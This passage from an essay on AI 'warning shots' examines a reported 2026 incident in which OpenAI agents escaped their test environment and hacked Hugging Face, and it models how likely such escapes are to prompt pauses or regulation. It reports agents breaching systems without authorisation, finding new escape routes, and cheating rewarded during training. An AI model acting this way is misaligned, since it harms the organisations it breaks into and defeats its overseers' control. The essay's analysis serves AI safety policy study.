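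The events of 2026 support part of this. OpenAI staff saw a sign in May, but the company did not recognize its importance for almost two months. When OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement in July, it said that models with advanced hacking skills should help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do. In the same announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive said the incident proved his company's long-held belief that safety requires broad access to AI. The company responsible and its victim both took the attack as a reason to give more people powerful AI, which is the kind of conclusion Yudkowsky and Soares predicted. The two companies may be right, since Hugging Face used AI to investigate the attack.

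The origins of the bills also fit the hopeful argument less well than the argument that a shock can produce strong action if people in government have already prepared for it. Congress and Anthropic had drafts from June to work with, and Australia had a committee.

The supplement was too pessimistic about the immediate reaction. It describes the response to earlier warning signs as a "collective shrug", which isn't a fair description of two training pauses and a national review. It also says that AI companies don't work out exactly what went wrong, but retrain a model until the bad behaviour becomes rare. After the July attack, however, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and the research groups METR and Redwood Research published another 91 pages. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two groups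 to look only at 7 to 13 July, which excluded the missed signs in May and the Medicare breach in June.

The Apollo 1 fire, which killed the mission's three astronauts during a launch rehearsal in January 1967, provides a standard for comparison. NASA's engineers understood every component, and they traced the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant pipe, in a cabin full of pure oxygen. According to the supplement, the redesigned spacecraft worked on fifteen of its next sixteen missions. People often imagine a warning shot working this way. The mission record doesn't measure how much the fire itself improved safety, because NASA never flew the old design for comparison and might have found the fault some other way.

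OpenAI's investigation resembles NASA's in one respect. OpenAI could trace the intrusion step by step and repair each weakness, but it is less certain why the agents behaved that way. Cheating became more common during one training run and was then rewarded, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the behavior. The research model got online in September, and agents found new escape routes during the pause, which suggests that repairing known weaknesses wasn't enough.

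The three-state example can include warning shots that backfire. As before, half of warning shots lead to regulation. Suppose another fifth lead to permanent haste, which raises the chance of catastrophe per period from 10% to 15%. The chance of catastrophe over five periods is then 35.4%, compared with 33.5% if warning shots never backfire and 41.0% if nobody reacts to them. If every warning shot that didn't lead to regulation led to haste, the chance would be 37.9%. With these invented numbers, warning shots still help on balance, but backfiring can remove more than half of the benefit.

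### Estimating probabilities from one year

Modellers can partly replace those invented numbers with observations in the case of delays. In the Medicare case, a breach stayed hidden for 54 days at a leading company, and a government that wanted to act needed two months to choose a policy. Other cases may be faster or slower, but a model in which governments respond within weeks would need some justification.

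The probability that an escape leads to a pause in training is harder to estimate. OpenAI had two widely reported escapes, in July and September, and paused training after both. The two decisions weren't independent, since the same managers made both within a few months. Even if they had been, a modeller who considered every probability of a pause equally likely beforehand would get a 95% range of 29% to 99%. OpenAI also gave two reasons for its August pause, which followed the July escape: the attack and Astra's hacking ability. The attack alone might not have been enough to cause a pause.

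The result depends even more on what counts as a warning shot. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. If each notification counted as a separate warning shot, two pauses would be a response rate of less than 2%.

The absence of a federal law in the United States is only weak evidence about how readily Congress responds to AI incidents. In a simple model, Congress is equally likely to be active, with a 90% chance per year of passing an AI safety law after an attack like the one in July, or inactive, with a 10% chance. If the chance is spread evenly over the year, an active Congress would still have passed nothing by early December with probability 42%, and an inactive one with probability 96%. The absence of a law therefore lowers the probability that Congress is active only from 50% to 31%. Even that drop is probably too large,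 since laws rarely pass in the first few months after an attack.

Rising capability is the most difficult confounder. Better agents can break into more systems, but they also frighten voters, attract investment and give companies more to lose by pausing. Incidents and regulation could therefore rise together even if neither affected the other. A single year of events doesn't show what would have happened if the agents had stayed in their test environment.

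Incident counts are also least complete for the latest months. If every breach took 84 days to surface, as the Medicare breach did, a count on 1 December would include nothing after 8 September. Incidents would seem to stop just before OpenAI's September pause, and an analyst could easily credit the pause with ending them.
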